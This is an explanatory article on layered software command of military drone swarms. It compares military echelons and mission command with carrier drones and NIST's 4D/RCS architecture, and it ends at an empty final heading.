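# Drone motherships and swarms of swarms: passing command authority down through layers of software

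## Military echelons, delegated authority and drone groups

Until recently, most military drones either had their own operator or flew in groups that followed a single program. A newer design arranges them in tiers. A person gives an order to software, which splits it into tasks for several groups of drones. Each group has a leader that runs its own software to assign work to individual aircraft. Several such groups under one higher controller make a swarm of swarms. Some of the leaders are carrier drones, or motherships, which are uncrewed aircraft or vessels that transport and release smaller drones.

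The design responds to a shortage of people. According to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*, Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its front-line units in 2025, and those units fly them one at a time, which takes more troops than other commanders can spare. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered companies up to $100 million for an orchestrator, software that accepts orders in ordinary language and directs machines of different makes. Lt. Gen. Frank Donovan, who leads the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted tools that let people "work the way they already command". On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on the program, which lets one operator direct a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

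Donovan's phrase raises the questions of whether layers of software work as a military chain of command or only copy its structure, and whether they remove the people who used to stand between the top commander and the weapon. Both answers depend on how a human chain of command works.

### Echelons and the narrowing of orders

An echelon is a level of military command with authority over the level below. The U.S. Army forms each echelon by grouping units of the one beneath it. The figures here come from the U.S. Department of War's *Military Units*.

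| Echelon | Made up of | Soldiers | Usual commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squad | 2–3 teams | 8–16 | Staff sergeant |
| Platoon | 2–4 squads | up to a few dozen | Lieutenant |
| Company | 3–5 platoons | 60–200 | Captain |
| Battalion | 3–5 companies | up to 1,000 | Lieutenant colonel |
| Brigade | 3 or more battalions | 3,000–5,000 | Colonel |

A lieutenant colonel with 1,000 soldiers gives orders to three, four or five captains, who give orders to their own subordinates. Each commander decides details that the commander above left open, so orders become more specific and cover less ground at each level. If a brigade has to cross a river, for example, the colonel might order one battalion to hold the far bank by dawn. The lieutenant colonel gives one company the bridge, the captain gives one platoon the houses that overlook it, and the lieutenant sends a squad to the nearest house. The squad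 leader then splits the squad into two teams, so that one can fire while the other moves.

### Mission command

An army has to decide how detailed each of these orders should be. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) describes an approach, also called mission command, in which the superior states the result and its purpose and the subordinate chooses the method. Prussian reformers developed the idea, which became known as Auftragstaktik ("mission tactics"), over the decades after Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, believed that no plan could be relied on past the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He also thought that a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's work until he can no longer do it all. The American version rests on a similar claim, that no single person knows enough to make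 every important decision in a battle or could keep up with the number of them. A U.S. Army regulation of 1905 already stated that an order should contain "everything which is beyond the independent authority of the subordinate, but nothing more".

The commander's intent keeps such a force working toward the same goal. It is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, meant to guide subordinates when plans fail. The U.S. Army wants it no longer than a brief paragraph and clear enough for soldiers two echelons down to remember. Each commander's intent must fit within that of the commander two levels up. In the river example, the lieutenant knows that the battalion wants the far bank. If the enemy has already blown up the bridge, the houses no longer matter, and the lieutenant can look for a ford.

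Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman of 4 April 1864 is the Army's model of the method. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and to damage the enemy's war resources as far inland as possible. He left the plan of campaign to Sherman but asked to see it. Sherman replied six days later with a specific plan and restated the purpose in his own words, saying he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Nathaniel Banks, another Union general. The reply let Grant check, before anyone marched, that Sherman had understood him.

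Under mission command, how tightly commanders control an operation depends on the task. The flight and landing of an air assault need exact timing, so commanders plan them in detail and leave more flexibility for the fighting on the ground. When orders no longer fit the situation, the Army requires subordinates to act on their own initiative within the commander's intent and to report as soon as they can. They must also weigh the possible gain against the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation.

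### Authority and responsibility, command and control

Authority is the right and power to judge, act or command, and a commander can delegate parts of it to subordinates. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2026), commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. They also assign portions of that responsibility to subordinates, without giving up any of their own. For example, a captain becomes answerable for a company, but the lieutenant colonel who commands the captain remains answerable for it too.

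Researchers who work on software agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, have also had to separate responsibility from authority. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) records both an agent's ownership, which ties it to the human responsible for it, and its delegation, which gives it a temporary right to act. In the paper's example, Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The right lapses when the period ends, but Alice still owns the agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) instead treats the transfer of responsibility and accountability as part of delegation, whether the delegate is a person or an AI system. Army doctrine rules out any transfer that would relieve the commander, and it is even less clear what the transfer would mean for a program, which cannot be court-martialed. Economists further distinguish formal authority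 (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision).

The U.S. Army defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. Only an individual can hold it, not a headquarters, and it "depends on actions only human beings can perform". Control is the regulation of forces to accomplish the mission as the commander intended. It consists of direction, feedback, information and communication, and much of it is calculation, such as working out how fast a unit can move and what it will consume. Software fits easily into control, but under the Army's definition it cannot hold command, though that definition does not establish what software is able to do.

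Even human officers can have control of a unit without having command of it. With approval from the President or the Secretary of Defense, foreign military officers may exercise operational or tactical control over U.S. Army units, but they may not command American soldiers. A mission controller, the highest software tier in a drone force, would be in a somewhat similar position because it would direct the force under someone else's authority.

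More control can also work against mission command. In *A New View of C2 Systems*, Larsen (2009), a Marine captain, complained that command-and-control systems were pulling the Marine Corps towards explicit, centralised control and stifling creativity. They sometimes added more friction than they removed, because more systems needed more operators and bandwidth. Software that lets one person direct everything could have the same effect, unless its designers leave real choices to the lower tiers.

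### Five features of a human chain of command

A software chain of command can be judged against five features of a human one: division of tasks, succession when a leader can no longer command, limits on what leaders may delegate, truthful reporting to superiors, and subordinates who use their own judgment, can refuse orders and are accountable for their actions.

The parts of a divided task can differ and depend on each other, as they do when one team fires and another moves. The commander has to divide the means, including time and information, to match those parts, and make sure that together they still achieve the task's purpose.

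In combat, a successor has to take command within minutes. On 8 October 1918, in the Argonne Forest, German fire killed Lt. Kirby Stewart, who led Corporal Alvin York's platoon. Sgt. Harry Parsons took over and sent a party of 17 under Sgt. Bernard Early around the German flank. The party captured some 70 Germans, and then a machine gun killed six of the Americans and wounded three. York, the highest-ranking man still unhurt, took charge of the remaining seven and came back with 132 prisoners. Rank had already determined who would take over, so nobody had to confer. A superior can also appoint a replacement. When Gen. Walton Walker, who commanded the Eighth Army, died in a jeep accident in Korea in December 1950, the Army's chief of staff telephoned Matthew Ridgway in Virginia and sent him to take over.

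Commanders keep some decisions and can lend authority for a fixed time only. The software equivalent is attenuation, the rule that a delegate can pass on only part of the authority it holds.

The chain also carries reports upward, and commanders depend on them to direct the battle. Wrong reports can lead to bad decisions, as they did during the Allied landings in Sicily in July 1943. High winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones, and small groups of them attacked whatever enemy positions they found. The defenders mistook each attack for a strong one, and their most exaggerated reports gave ten times the real number of attackers. Some German commanders counterattacked where there was nobody to attack, and others surrendered to much smaller forces. The defenders may well have reported honestly, so reports need to be accurate as well as honest.

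The person at each post in the chain can also judge an order, not just carry it out. Soldiers owe obedience only to lawful orders, so a squad leader ordered to shoot prisoners has to refuse and can be tried for obeying. Engineers can specify how a drone group divides tasks or replaces a leader, but it is much less clear how they could specify accountability for an act.

### Drone groups, tiers and recursive delegation

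A drone group is a set of drones that share a task under one group leader, a program that may run on one of the drones or elsewhere. A tier is a level of decision-making software that receives tasks from above and issues tasks below. It corresponds to a military echelon, with a program instead of a commander.

A large drone formation does not necessarily have tiers of command. One program can compute paths for hundreds of drones, which need only follow them. In earlier U.S. military trials, according to Defense One, LOCUST used choreographed manoeuvres and SWARM put about a dozen autonomous boats through very simple ones. The present aim is to put a human, or at least human judgment, above drones that make their own decisions.

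An intermediate layer of software is a tier only if it has decisions left to make. A carrier drone responsible for 18 smaller aircraft is a tier if it receives the task of searching a stretch of coast and works out how to divide the search among them. If it receives 18 finished flight paths and transmits them, it is a radio relay. When an aircraft crashes, a tier can redirect the others to cover the gap, while a relay has to wait for new paths. Because tiers are levels of decision rather than hardware, two of them can run on the same computer.

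Delegation is recursive when whoever receives a task may split it and delegate the parts in the same way. Armies work like this, since the basic techniques of command are the same at every echelon. For software agents, *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as a contract between a human and an agent, which may pass portions of its authority to another agent. One variant limits how many times authority may be passed on. According to *AI Identity* (2026), once one agent has delegated to a second and the second to a third, no system in commercial use can establish who authorised the final action.

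In a hypothetical force, one human gives an order to a mission controller, which is software running on a computer on the ground. The controller tasks 4 carrier drones, each carrier tasks 3 group leaders, and each group leader, itself a drone, tasks 5 more, for a total of 76 aircraft (4 + 12 + 60). Software gives orders at 17 points (the controller, 4 carriers and 12 group leaders), none of which directs more than five drones. An order passes through four handoffs, from the human to the controller, then to a carrier, a group leader and a drone at the bottom. If the rules allowed only three handoffs, the group leaders would receive tasks that they could not pass on.

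An Army company of four platoons with three squads each has the same structure. A captain, four lieutenants and twelve staff sergeants fill its 17 leadership positions, and the human in the drone force has the position of their battalion commander. In one round of tasking, that human issues one order and software issues the other 76, one to each aircraft.

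## Carrier drones as transport, radio relay or commander

Most of a carrier drone's work is transport and communication, although the word "mothership" suggests a commander. A carrier can carry smaller drones, release them, relay signals between them and people, share data from its own sensors, assign them tasks after release, and recover them. It is a tier of command only if it assigns tasks. A carrier that chooses when to release the smaller drones may still have no influence on what they do next.

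In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, the carriers were trucks that only transported and released the drones. According to Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work*, Ukrainian agents hired truck drivers to take wooden sheds to places near the bases, and the drivers did not know the sheds held drones. The roofs lifted and 117 quadcopters flew out. Ukrainian operators piloted them remotely, and if the signal lagged or failed, software on each drone took over and steered it towards the type of bomber it was trained to recognise.

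A unit can also carry its drones in one vehicle and command them from another. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) describes China's Atlas system, which has separate vehicles for launch, command and support. A ground vehicle also carried the drones in a demonstration by the American company Scout AI.

Relaying signals and sharing sensor data are closer to command than transport is. A relay only transmits decisions, but sensor data can change them. For example, an operator might send a drone to look at a ship that the carrier's radar has detected. The operator still makes that decision, but if the carrier's own software picks the drone and sends it, the carrier becomes a tier of command.

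Recovering drones is largely a mechanical problem, which a ship can solve with a dock. Honrada (2026), in *China pairs undersea drone mothership with multidomain war vision*, reports on a vessel under construction in Shanghai that may be the first dedicated mothership for very large underwater drones. Satellite photographs show a hull about 200 metres long, a hangar with room for perhaps four drones, and an open-bottomed stern with a cradle for launching and recovering them. The vessel could maintain and rearm the drones far from China's coast without controlling where they go. China's military has not commented on the vessel, and it may have a civilian purpose.

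### Telling a commander from a relay

A carrier drone's role depends on who chooses the released drones' tasks, where that choice is computed, and what happens when the link to humans fails.

It is hard to tell from outside where the computing happens. In the earlier example of a carrier whose 18 drones search a coast, film of the release would look the same whether software on the carrier had divided the coast among the drones or software at a ground station had done so and sent out the results through the carrier's radio.

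*Rheinmetall pitches unmanned mothership full of tiny attack drones* (Gosselin-Malo, 2023) describes a promotional video from the German company Rheinmetall. In the video, a carrier based on the Luna reconnaissance drone tracks a truck to a shed and releases small explosive drones, which destroy a sensor on the perimeter and then the truck. It is unclear whether an operator, the carrier or the drones themselves chose the order of the targets. Rheinmetall called the video a proof of concept and said that its elements were at different stages of development.

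Cutting the link to humans is a better test of whether a carrier is in command, because a carrier that only relays orders would then have no new ones to pass on. But new tasks after the break would not prove that the carrier issued them, since the drones might have divided the work among themselves. In the U.S. Air Force's 2021 Golden Horde trials, according to Scientific American, four bombs communicated after release to decide which would hit which target. The clearest proof of command would therefore be a carrier whose own computer changed the released drones' tasks while no human could reach the carrier.

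### Short range and the radio horizon

Carriers exist because small drones cannot fly far. Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, told Gosselin-Malo that Ukraine needed a way to deliver explosive quadcopters beyond their own range. Drones that trail an optical fibre, which jammers cannot affect, reach only about 10–20 km, according to Army Technology.

Drones that use radio run into the curvature of the Earth. At the frequencies that carry video, radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the ground eventually blocks them. From a height h, the horizon lies at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. With h in metres, that comes to 3.57√h km. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, and engineers allow for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger, which raises the constant to 4.12. Two antennas lose sight of each other when their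 horizons no longer meet, so the greatest distance between them is the sum of the two:

d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂) km

The horizon limits direct radio contact between a drone flying at 100 m and an operator's antenna on a 10 m mast to 4.12 × (√100 + √10), or about 54 km. With the antenna on a carrier at 3,000 m, the limit is 4.12 × (√100 + √3,000), or about 267 km. The carrier also needs a link to the operator, and the 10 m mast can reach it at up to 239 km. In principle, one carrier could therefore keep an operator in contact with a drone about 500 km away.

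A taller mast extends range far less than a carrier drone does. The Austrian company Schiebel, which makes the S-100 uncrewed helicopter, has introduced a mobile antenna mast that extends to 25 m, according to Janes. For a drone at 100 m, replacing a 10 m mast with a 25 m one adds less than 8 km, while using the carrier adds more than 200 km. The carrier's relative advantage grows as the drone descends. When the drone is 10 m above the ground, the 10 m mast loses line of sight beyond 26 km, while the carrier can still reach the drone at 239 km.

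Real links are shorter than the formula suggests because hills and buildings block radio signals, small drones have weak transmitters, and an enemy can jam the link. Height also makes the carrier easier to find, because the same formula applies to radar. A radar on a 10 m mast could in principle detect the carrier at 239 km.

If 18 drones depend on one carrier's link to the ground, a jammer that breaks that link cuts people off from all 18. The carrier may still be able to reach its drones, which are closer to it, so the designer has to decide in advance whether they should go home, carry on with their last orders or take new ones from the carrier. A carrier that relays everything already receives each drone's position and video, and it has more room for a computer than the drones do. Letting it assign tasks as well mostly requires software, which is why carriers tend to take on command over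 time.

Designers can avoid this drift by putting the decisions in the released drones, as Ukraine did for Spiderweb. A drone that can finish its task alone needs neither a relay nor a commander after release, but without either it can't receive new orders if the task changes.

### Four carriers compared

The table compares four carriers on the questions. It leaves out what happens when the link to humans fails, because no public account describes this for any of them.

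| Carrier | Jobs shown or claimed | Who or what chooses the released drones' tasks | Where the choice is computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOGOL-M (Ukraine) | Carriage and release in combat | The released drones identify their own targets, by official and company claims | On the released drones |
| Molniya-2 (Russia) | Carriage, in thin reports | Unknown | Unknown |
| Jiutian (China) | Flight, with release only in a rendering | Unknown | Unknown |
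| S-100 (Austria) | Carriage, release and relay in a trial | Apparently people on the ground | Apparently on the ground |

Ukraine's armed forces have used the GOGOL-M, a fixed-wing aircraft that carries a small drone under each wing. According to Army Technology, the Ukrainian government confirmed that the carrier took its drones up to 100 km out, after which it returns to base for reuse. The released drones can supposedly identify and strike parked aircraft, air defences and other military targets on their own. A mission is said to cost $10,000, compared with $3–5 million for a conventional missile strike. These claims come from a government at war and a company selling the product, and details of the strikes remain classified.

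The maker, Strategy Force Solutions, has also said that the carrier runs an AI system called SmartPilot, which combines data from many sensors to perceive its surroundings and recognise targets. Recognising targets is separate from deciding which drone should attack each one. The carrier could give its drones tasks before release, but it has less and less chance to change them as it flies home. If the claims are true, GOGOL-M's released drones have a good deal of autonomy, but there is no demonstrated tier of command above them.

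Evidence about Russian carriers is much weaker. The Molniya-2, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, is reputed to carry smaller drones, but there is no solid public evidence that it does more than transport them. In 2023, Bendett told Gosselin-Malo that Russian officials had recently discussed launching a small combat drone, also called Molniya, from the larger Grom. Those discussions do not establish that a launch took place, let alone that the Grom would have directed the Molniya afterward.

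China's Jiutian is far larger than any of these. Its maker, the state-owned Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), says it has a wingspan of 25 metres, a maximum take-off weight of 16 tonnes and a payload of 6 tonnes (Trevithick, *China's High-Flying Swarm Mothership Drone Has Flown*, 2025). The extended-range version of the American MQ-9 Reaper weighs less than half as much. China Daily's *Large, unmanned jet makes maiden flight* (2025) reports that the Jiutian's internal bay can hold more than 100 small attack drones or loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, then dive into it.

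On 11 December 2025 a Jiutian prototype made a short flight from Pucheng, in Shaanxi province, to test its overall design and basic flight performance. The release of a swarm has appeared only in a rendering on Chinese state television. In September 2026, Honrada cited the December flight when describing the aircraft and mentioned no later release test. According to The Aviationist (2025), AVIC may be aiming mainly at foreign buyers, and the Chinese armed forces have shown little sign of interest.

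The Jiutian would need a way to handle losing its link, because it could fly far from its operators. At its stated ceiling of 15,000 m, an antenna on a 10 m mast could reach it from at most about 518 km away, while AVIC gives its range as 7,000 km. Beyond the horizon it would depend on satellites or other relays, and Trevithick notes a dome on the nose consistent with a long-distance communications antenna. The aircraft might also serve as a relay for others. AVIC has not shown which decisions, if any, the aircraft would make if it lost contact.

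A much smaller Chinese carrier has already released a drone in flight. *Chinese company Zhongtian Feilong unveils UAV 'mothership'* (Murray and Dominguez) describes a company video in which a vertical take-off drone releases a smaller one. The company called it a technical verification flight and said that the released aircraft could do reconnaissance or attack. The video is evidence that the carrier can transport and release a drone, the same two jobs that the trucks did in Spiderweb.

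On 18 November 2026 Schiebel announced that an S-100 helicopter had released a high-speed camera drone, the HSCD-1, while flying over Austria, according to InternetUA's *Нове застосування вертольотів* (2026) ("A new use for helicopters"). The drone came from the Polish branch of OSIRIS AI, a Ukrainian company. After separation it flew on by itself, but the helicopter relayed its control signals and video, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian OSIRIS AI and Austrian Schiebel Test Launched HSCD-1 Drone* (2026). Schiebel says the S-100's standard data link has a range of up to 200 km. By the horizon formula, the helicopter would have to fly above roughly 2,000 m for an antenna on a 10 m mast to reach it at that distance.

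InternetUA calls the S-100 a platform for airborne command as well as video relay. It passed commands on, but nothing in the published descriptions suggests that it generated them, and they presumably came from the ground station. The companies used an inert version of the drone and want to add interceptors, which would attack other drones. If the link broke during a chase, a human controlling an interceptor would have only moments to react, so the designers would have more reason to move decisions into the air.

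### The PLA Daily analysis and its doubts

In July 2026 the PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, published an analysis of carrier drones by Liu Fan and Liu Han, which appeared online at 中国军网 as *无人机母机* ("Drone motherships"). Liu and Liu think carriers are turning from simple transports into hubs that combine carriage, command and communications relay. A carrier can stay airborne for a long time and has room for powerful computers, so in their view it is well suited to merging intelligence and directing other aircraft. It could also release cheap drones from outside the range of an enemy's air defences.

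Liu and Liu offer modest evidence for the move towards command. Singapore's armed forces tested the DefendTex D155 in an exercise, checked that it could release its load, and partly connected it to the army's digital command system. That connection could deliver orders to the carrier without letting it issue any. Turkish tests of the Aksungur, a larger fixed-wing drone, showed what Liu and Liu call the potential to direct different kinds of smaller drones, which falls far short of a test in which the Aksungur did so unaided. Liu and Liu rely on foreign press reports and never mention the Jiutian, so their article is a poor guide to China's plans.

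Liu and Liu are more persuasive about the obstacles. A carrier has to survive, because an enemy who shoots it down also destroys everything on board. Stealth, long endurance and protection against jamming would help, but they raise the price and take up space that could hold drones. They put the cost of one American MQ-20 Avenger at over $10 million. Loaded with dozens of loitering munitions, it would be worth about as much as a light fighter. Liu and Liu also mention a 2023 combat test in the Middle East in which a carrier had to abandon its mission because it could not avoid shoulder-fired missiles. They don't name the aircraft or its operator, so the account is hard to check.

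Bendett's answer to the same problem was to make carriers cheaper, since an enemy can target them. GOGOL-M follows that approach, if its stated cost is right. But a cheap carrier has less capacity for the computers and protected radios that a commander would need. The carrier best able to direct a large group may therefore also be the one whose loss would harm its owner most.

Recovery in flight is harder still. The best-known attempt was Gremlins, a programme of the U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In 2021, after several failures, a C-130 transport plane caught an X-61 drone in the air for the first time. The C-130 has a human crew, so the test did not involve a carrier drone. Liu and Liu add that the test was held in near-ideal conditions, while combat may bring rough weather, jamming and damage to the returning drone. They say the MQ-20 has launched, recovered and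 redeployed small drones, but give no details, and they conclude that nobody yet has a recovery system that works reliably in heavy fighting.

Without recovery, a carrier's drones are expendable or have to land elsewhere. Recovery also affects command, because a carrier that takes its drones back could recharge them and give them a new task, while one that can only release them has fewer drones available after each release.

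Whether a carrier could command a swarm depends most directly on control under jamming. Liu and Liu see serious bottlenecks in keeping a swarm's members in contact, reassigning tasks as a battle changes and letting AI make decisions for the whole group. A swarm could get out of control, hit friendly forces or lose coordination, and they know of no mature solution. They also warn that a broken link or a fault in the central AI could lead to strikes on civilians. Moving decisions from a distant ground station to a carrier shortens the link to the drones, but jammers can attack the shorter link too, and a fault in the carrier's software would affect every drone under it.

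Liu and Liu also list Ukraine's Gara Neith and Dovbush T10, which they describe as quick conversions of existing aircraft, and the American MQ-1C. These bring the number of uncrewed carrier aircraft described here to thirteen, including proposals such as the Grom. None has been shown to assign tasks on its own, but armed forces have reasons to keep such an ability secret, so some carriers may already have it. A software update could turn a relay into a tier of command without changing the aircraft's appearance.

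## How a mission is divided from one software tier to the next

A carrier drone that commands others needs software that can divide one task into several. The clearest design for such software is 4D/RCS, which the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed for the Army's self-driving ground vehicles. It is a reference architecture, a general plan of a system's parts and the messages they exchange, which engineers use to build particular systems. In *4D/RCS*, Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002) extended it to a battalion of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. They wrote that it assigns duties and responsibilities in a way that closely follows the military's existing command structure, and they expected human commanders to find this intuitive.

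NIST's Real-time Control System (RCS) first controlled a laboratory robot. In *RCS*, Albus and Barbera trace the design to a theory of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement. The "4D" comes from a German approach to machine vision that NIST added later. Engineers then extended the design upwards, from motors to vehicles to military units.

Albus (1997), in *4-D/RCS*, copied the military arrangement in which each officer belongs to two units. A platoon leader, for example, is a subordinate in the company and the commander of the platoon. In 4D/RCS a person or a program can fill any such post, in any combination, without changing the organisation chart, so an army can use the architecture whether it keeps its lieutenants or replaces them with software.

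### What one node does

The basic unit of 4D/RCS is the node, which does the work of one post. It keeps a model of the world up to date using sensors and reports, estimates the value of possible actions, and plans and supervises its subordinates' work.

A node starts work on a task when it receives a command from the node above. The command specifies the task and its goal, the object it concerns, and details such as speed, priority and acceptable risk. It also includes the next task, so the node can plan beyond the current one. The node looks the task up in a library of tasks it can perform. If the task isn't there, or the node lacks the resources for it, or the necessary conditions aren't met, the node reports that it can't carry out the command and why. A soldier can also refuse an order because it is unlawful. A designer could make a legal rule one of the conditions, but the node would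 check only what someone had written into that rule.

Meanwhile the node keeps its world model up to date. It predicts what its sensors should detect, compares the prediction with what they detect, and corrects the model. If the model contains a tank behind some trees and later images fit that, the node becomes more confident that the tank is there. If they don't, the node eventually removes the tank from the model and tries another explanation.

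The node then searches for a plan. Its job assignor divides the task into jobs for the subordinates and allocates resources to them. A scheduler for each subordinate turns its job into a timed series of steps. The node simulates the result with its world model and scores it for cost, risk and benefit. It keeps the new plan if it scores better than the best one so far, and continues searching until the planning time runs out. It can then use the best plan it has found. Subordinates receive their jobs only after the node has compared the candidate plans.

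The scores depend on priorities set higher up. When contact with the enemy is likely, for example, the software heavily penalises roads and open ground, so the best-scoring route runs along the tree line. When contact is unlikely, the road scores best. Changing one of the node's assumptions about the enemy can therefore alter the behaviour of every vehicle below it.

Finally, the node carries out the plan and reports on it. For each subordinate, a program called an executor sends the next job and compares the results with the plan. It corrects small errors itself. If an error is too large, it orders a prepared emergency action, such as stopping or taking cover, while the planner looks for a new plan. The problem passes to the node above only if replanning also fails. The node also sends up routine reports, which can include a forecast. In one example, a vehicle's driving software reports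 the vehicle's predicted position at the deadline, so the level above can adjust before the vehicle is late.

Albus and colleagues also let the designer choose how much freedom subordinates have. If the job assignor does most of the scheduling, they call this micro-management. If it only supervises, the subordinates' schedulers can negotiate jobs and resources among themselves. A military-style hierarchy can use either arrangement, though mission command is closer to the second.

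### The same node at every level

4D/RCS repeats this node from the battalion down to the individual motor. The scale of the node's maps, the length of its plans and its command vocabulary (the list of tasks it can accept) change from level to level. In the vocabularies for the Army's Demo III test vehicles, a section (a small group of vehicles) can accept orders to reconnoitre an area or search it cooperatively. A vehicle can accept orders to reconnoitre part of that area, send an image or hide from the enemy. Its driving system can accept a command to go to a hill crest, for example, and the levels below accept little more than positions, speeds and forces. Every vocabulary includes an emergency stop and an abort command.

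A vocabulary also restricts what a superior can order. The published Demo III lists cover movement, observation and reporting, and none contains a command to attack, although the architecture allows for weapons. The lists also lack a general order to achieve a purpose by whatever means seem best. Albus and colleagues say that a task's details may include why it should be done, but their examples for the section are details such as formation, time of completion and acceptable risk. A lieutenant who knows what the bridge was for can look for a ford on learning that it has gone, but a node could do the same only if its library and scoring covered that case.

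The lower nodes also have less freedom to devise their own tactics. A computer can quickly search a two-dimensional map for a route, but choosing tactics means searching all the possible combinations of states and actions. In 2002 this was too slow for nodes that had to replan more often than once every few minutes, so they chose from recipes that programmers had prepared in advance, and simulated them when more than one fitted. A node that chooses from a fixed set of recipes still has less discretion than a sergeant, though faster computers presumably now let some of these nodes search for tactics, and controllers can now learn how to divide tasks.

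People can enter the hierarchy at any node through its operator interface. They can watch the node's maps and plans, change its priorities, give it a new command, take over the steering, or halt it. They can also verify targets and authorise the use of weapons. A colonel could in principle bypass every intermediate level and steer one vehicle, which is the kind of interference Moltke warned commanders against.

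The layers keep the amount of planning at each node small. A single planner that fixed every motor command for a day, at intervals of 5 milliseconds, would need 17.28 million steps for each motor. In 4D/RCS, each level plans about ten steps, and each step becomes a task for the level below. Albus and colleagues estimate the number of levels N from the longest and shortest planning horizons, P_H and P_L, and the typical number of steps in a plan, k:

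N ≈ log_k(P_H / P_L)

With a longest horizon of 24 hours, a shortest of 0.05 seconds and ten steps per plan, the formula gives about 6.2. This rounds to six gaps between levels, which means seven levels. Because only the near future needs fine detail, seven plans of about ten steps each can replace the 17.28 million steps.

### Planning horizons and human approval

*4D/RCS A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, an April 2002 conference paper by Albus, gives horizons for those seven levels. As a rule, each level should replan within about a tenth of its horizon. The table applies this rule to the hypothetical force of 76 aircraft, treating the mission controller as the battalion, the 4 carriers as platoons and the 12 group leaders as sections. The last column shows how often one person would have to approve a plan to approve every plan at that level. For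 the three lowest levels, the table assumes only one node per aircraft.

| Level in 4D/RCS | Plans ahead | Replans every | Place in the drone force | New plans for one approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 24 hours | 2.4 hours | Mission controller | One every 2.4 hours |
| Platoon | 2 hours | 12 minutes | 4 carriers | One every 3 minutes |
| Section | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 12 group leaders | One every 5 seconds |
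| Vehicle | 50 seconds | 5 seconds | 76 aircraft | About 15 a second |
| Subsystem | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | Within each aircraft | Over 150 a second |
| Primitive | 0.5 seconds | 0.05 seconds | Within each aircraft | Over 1,500 a second |
| Servo | 0.05 seconds | 0.005 seconds | Within each aircraft | Over 15,000 a second |

One person could approve every plan the mission controller makes, and could perhaps keep up with the carriers' plans while doing nothing else. Approving the group leaders' plans would take a separate person for each group, who would have a minute to understand each plan before the next one arrived. An aircraft's own plans change too fast for a person to approve, even one who watches only that aircraft.

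These numbers are illustrative, and Albus and colleagues used different ones a few months later. They added a company level between battalion and platoon, cut the platoon's horizon to one hour and had it replan every 5 minutes. Replanning that often would leave an approver in the drone force 75 seconds for each carrier's plan. In their example battalion, however, the designers assumed that people would be present at the platoon level and could review plans there. Each platoon headquarters had a vehicle with a driver, a commander and a workstation for two or four soldiers.

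If nothing unexpected happens, the planner drops the step it has just completed and adds one at the end, so a person could review only plans that change the steps in between. But those changes will be most frequent when the situation is changing fastest, which is also when the reviewer has the least time. A designer could instead require consent before particular steps, such as using a weapon, and let the rest of the plan continue. Plan approval would still not cover the executors' emergency actions, which in the August 2002 figures can start within 5 seconds at platoon level and 2 seconds at section level.

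### Surrogate superiors

Battlefield radio links are slow and unreliable, so a vehicle may be out of contact with its superiors for long periods. Albus and colleagues therefore put copies of the superior nodes inside each vehicle. These surrogates plan on the timescales of the section, the platoon and the higher levels, and estimate what the real superiors would order if they could reach the vehicle.

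The surrogates have other uses. A vehicle that contains a platoon node can take over a superior's duties if necessary, although the vehicles also need a way to decide which one does so. A human platoon leader can give a platoon-level order to a single vehicle, whose surrogate turns it into orders for the vehicle. Each surrogate handles tasks of one length, so the node that plans the next minute does not also have to plan the next day.

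Surrogates are the closest thing in 4D/RCS to commander's intent, but they go further because they are meant to reproduce the superior's decisions. In 1997, Albus wrote that the surrogate of a company headquarters would decide as the real headquarters does to the extent that the two had the same information.

That condition is hardest to meet when the link fails, which is when the surrogate is most needed. Headquarters keeps receiving reports that the vehicle doesn't get, and the vehicle sees things that headquarters doesn't. If two vehicles also lose contact with each other, their predictions of the platoon's orders can conflict. Each might conclude from its own data that the platoon would send it to guard the same crossroads, leaving another one empty. A short statement of purpose is less precise than a copied planner, but it goes out of date more slowly.

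### What the Demo III vehicles could do

The evidence for 4D/RCS comes mostly from its lowest levels. In April 2002, Albus reported that engineers had more or less completed the planning software for three levels on the Demo III vehicles: servo, primitive and the driving subsystem. The vehicles regularly crossed more than a kilometre of woods, fields and hills without human intervention, and at night they could cross difficult terrain faster and more reliably than human drivers. They sometimes got stuck, or people had to stop them to prevent an accident. Their laser sensors also registered dust clouds as solid obstacles.

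The vehicle and section levels were still to come. Albus expected the first to add tactical behaviour and the second to let vehicles cooperate. The trials therefore supported the use of layers for driving a vehicle but did not test whether software could command a group. Albus concluded that Demo III had validated the architecture's basic principles, which is a fair conclusion about control within one vehicle but optimistic if applied to a battalion.

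Albus and Barbera (2006) report in *Intelligent Control and Tactical Behavior Development* that engineering tests in 2002–03 showed that the driving technology was ready as a prototype in realistic conditions. NIST and the Army then turned to methods for giving ground and air vehicles tactical behaviour.

### Nested decision loops for drone swarms

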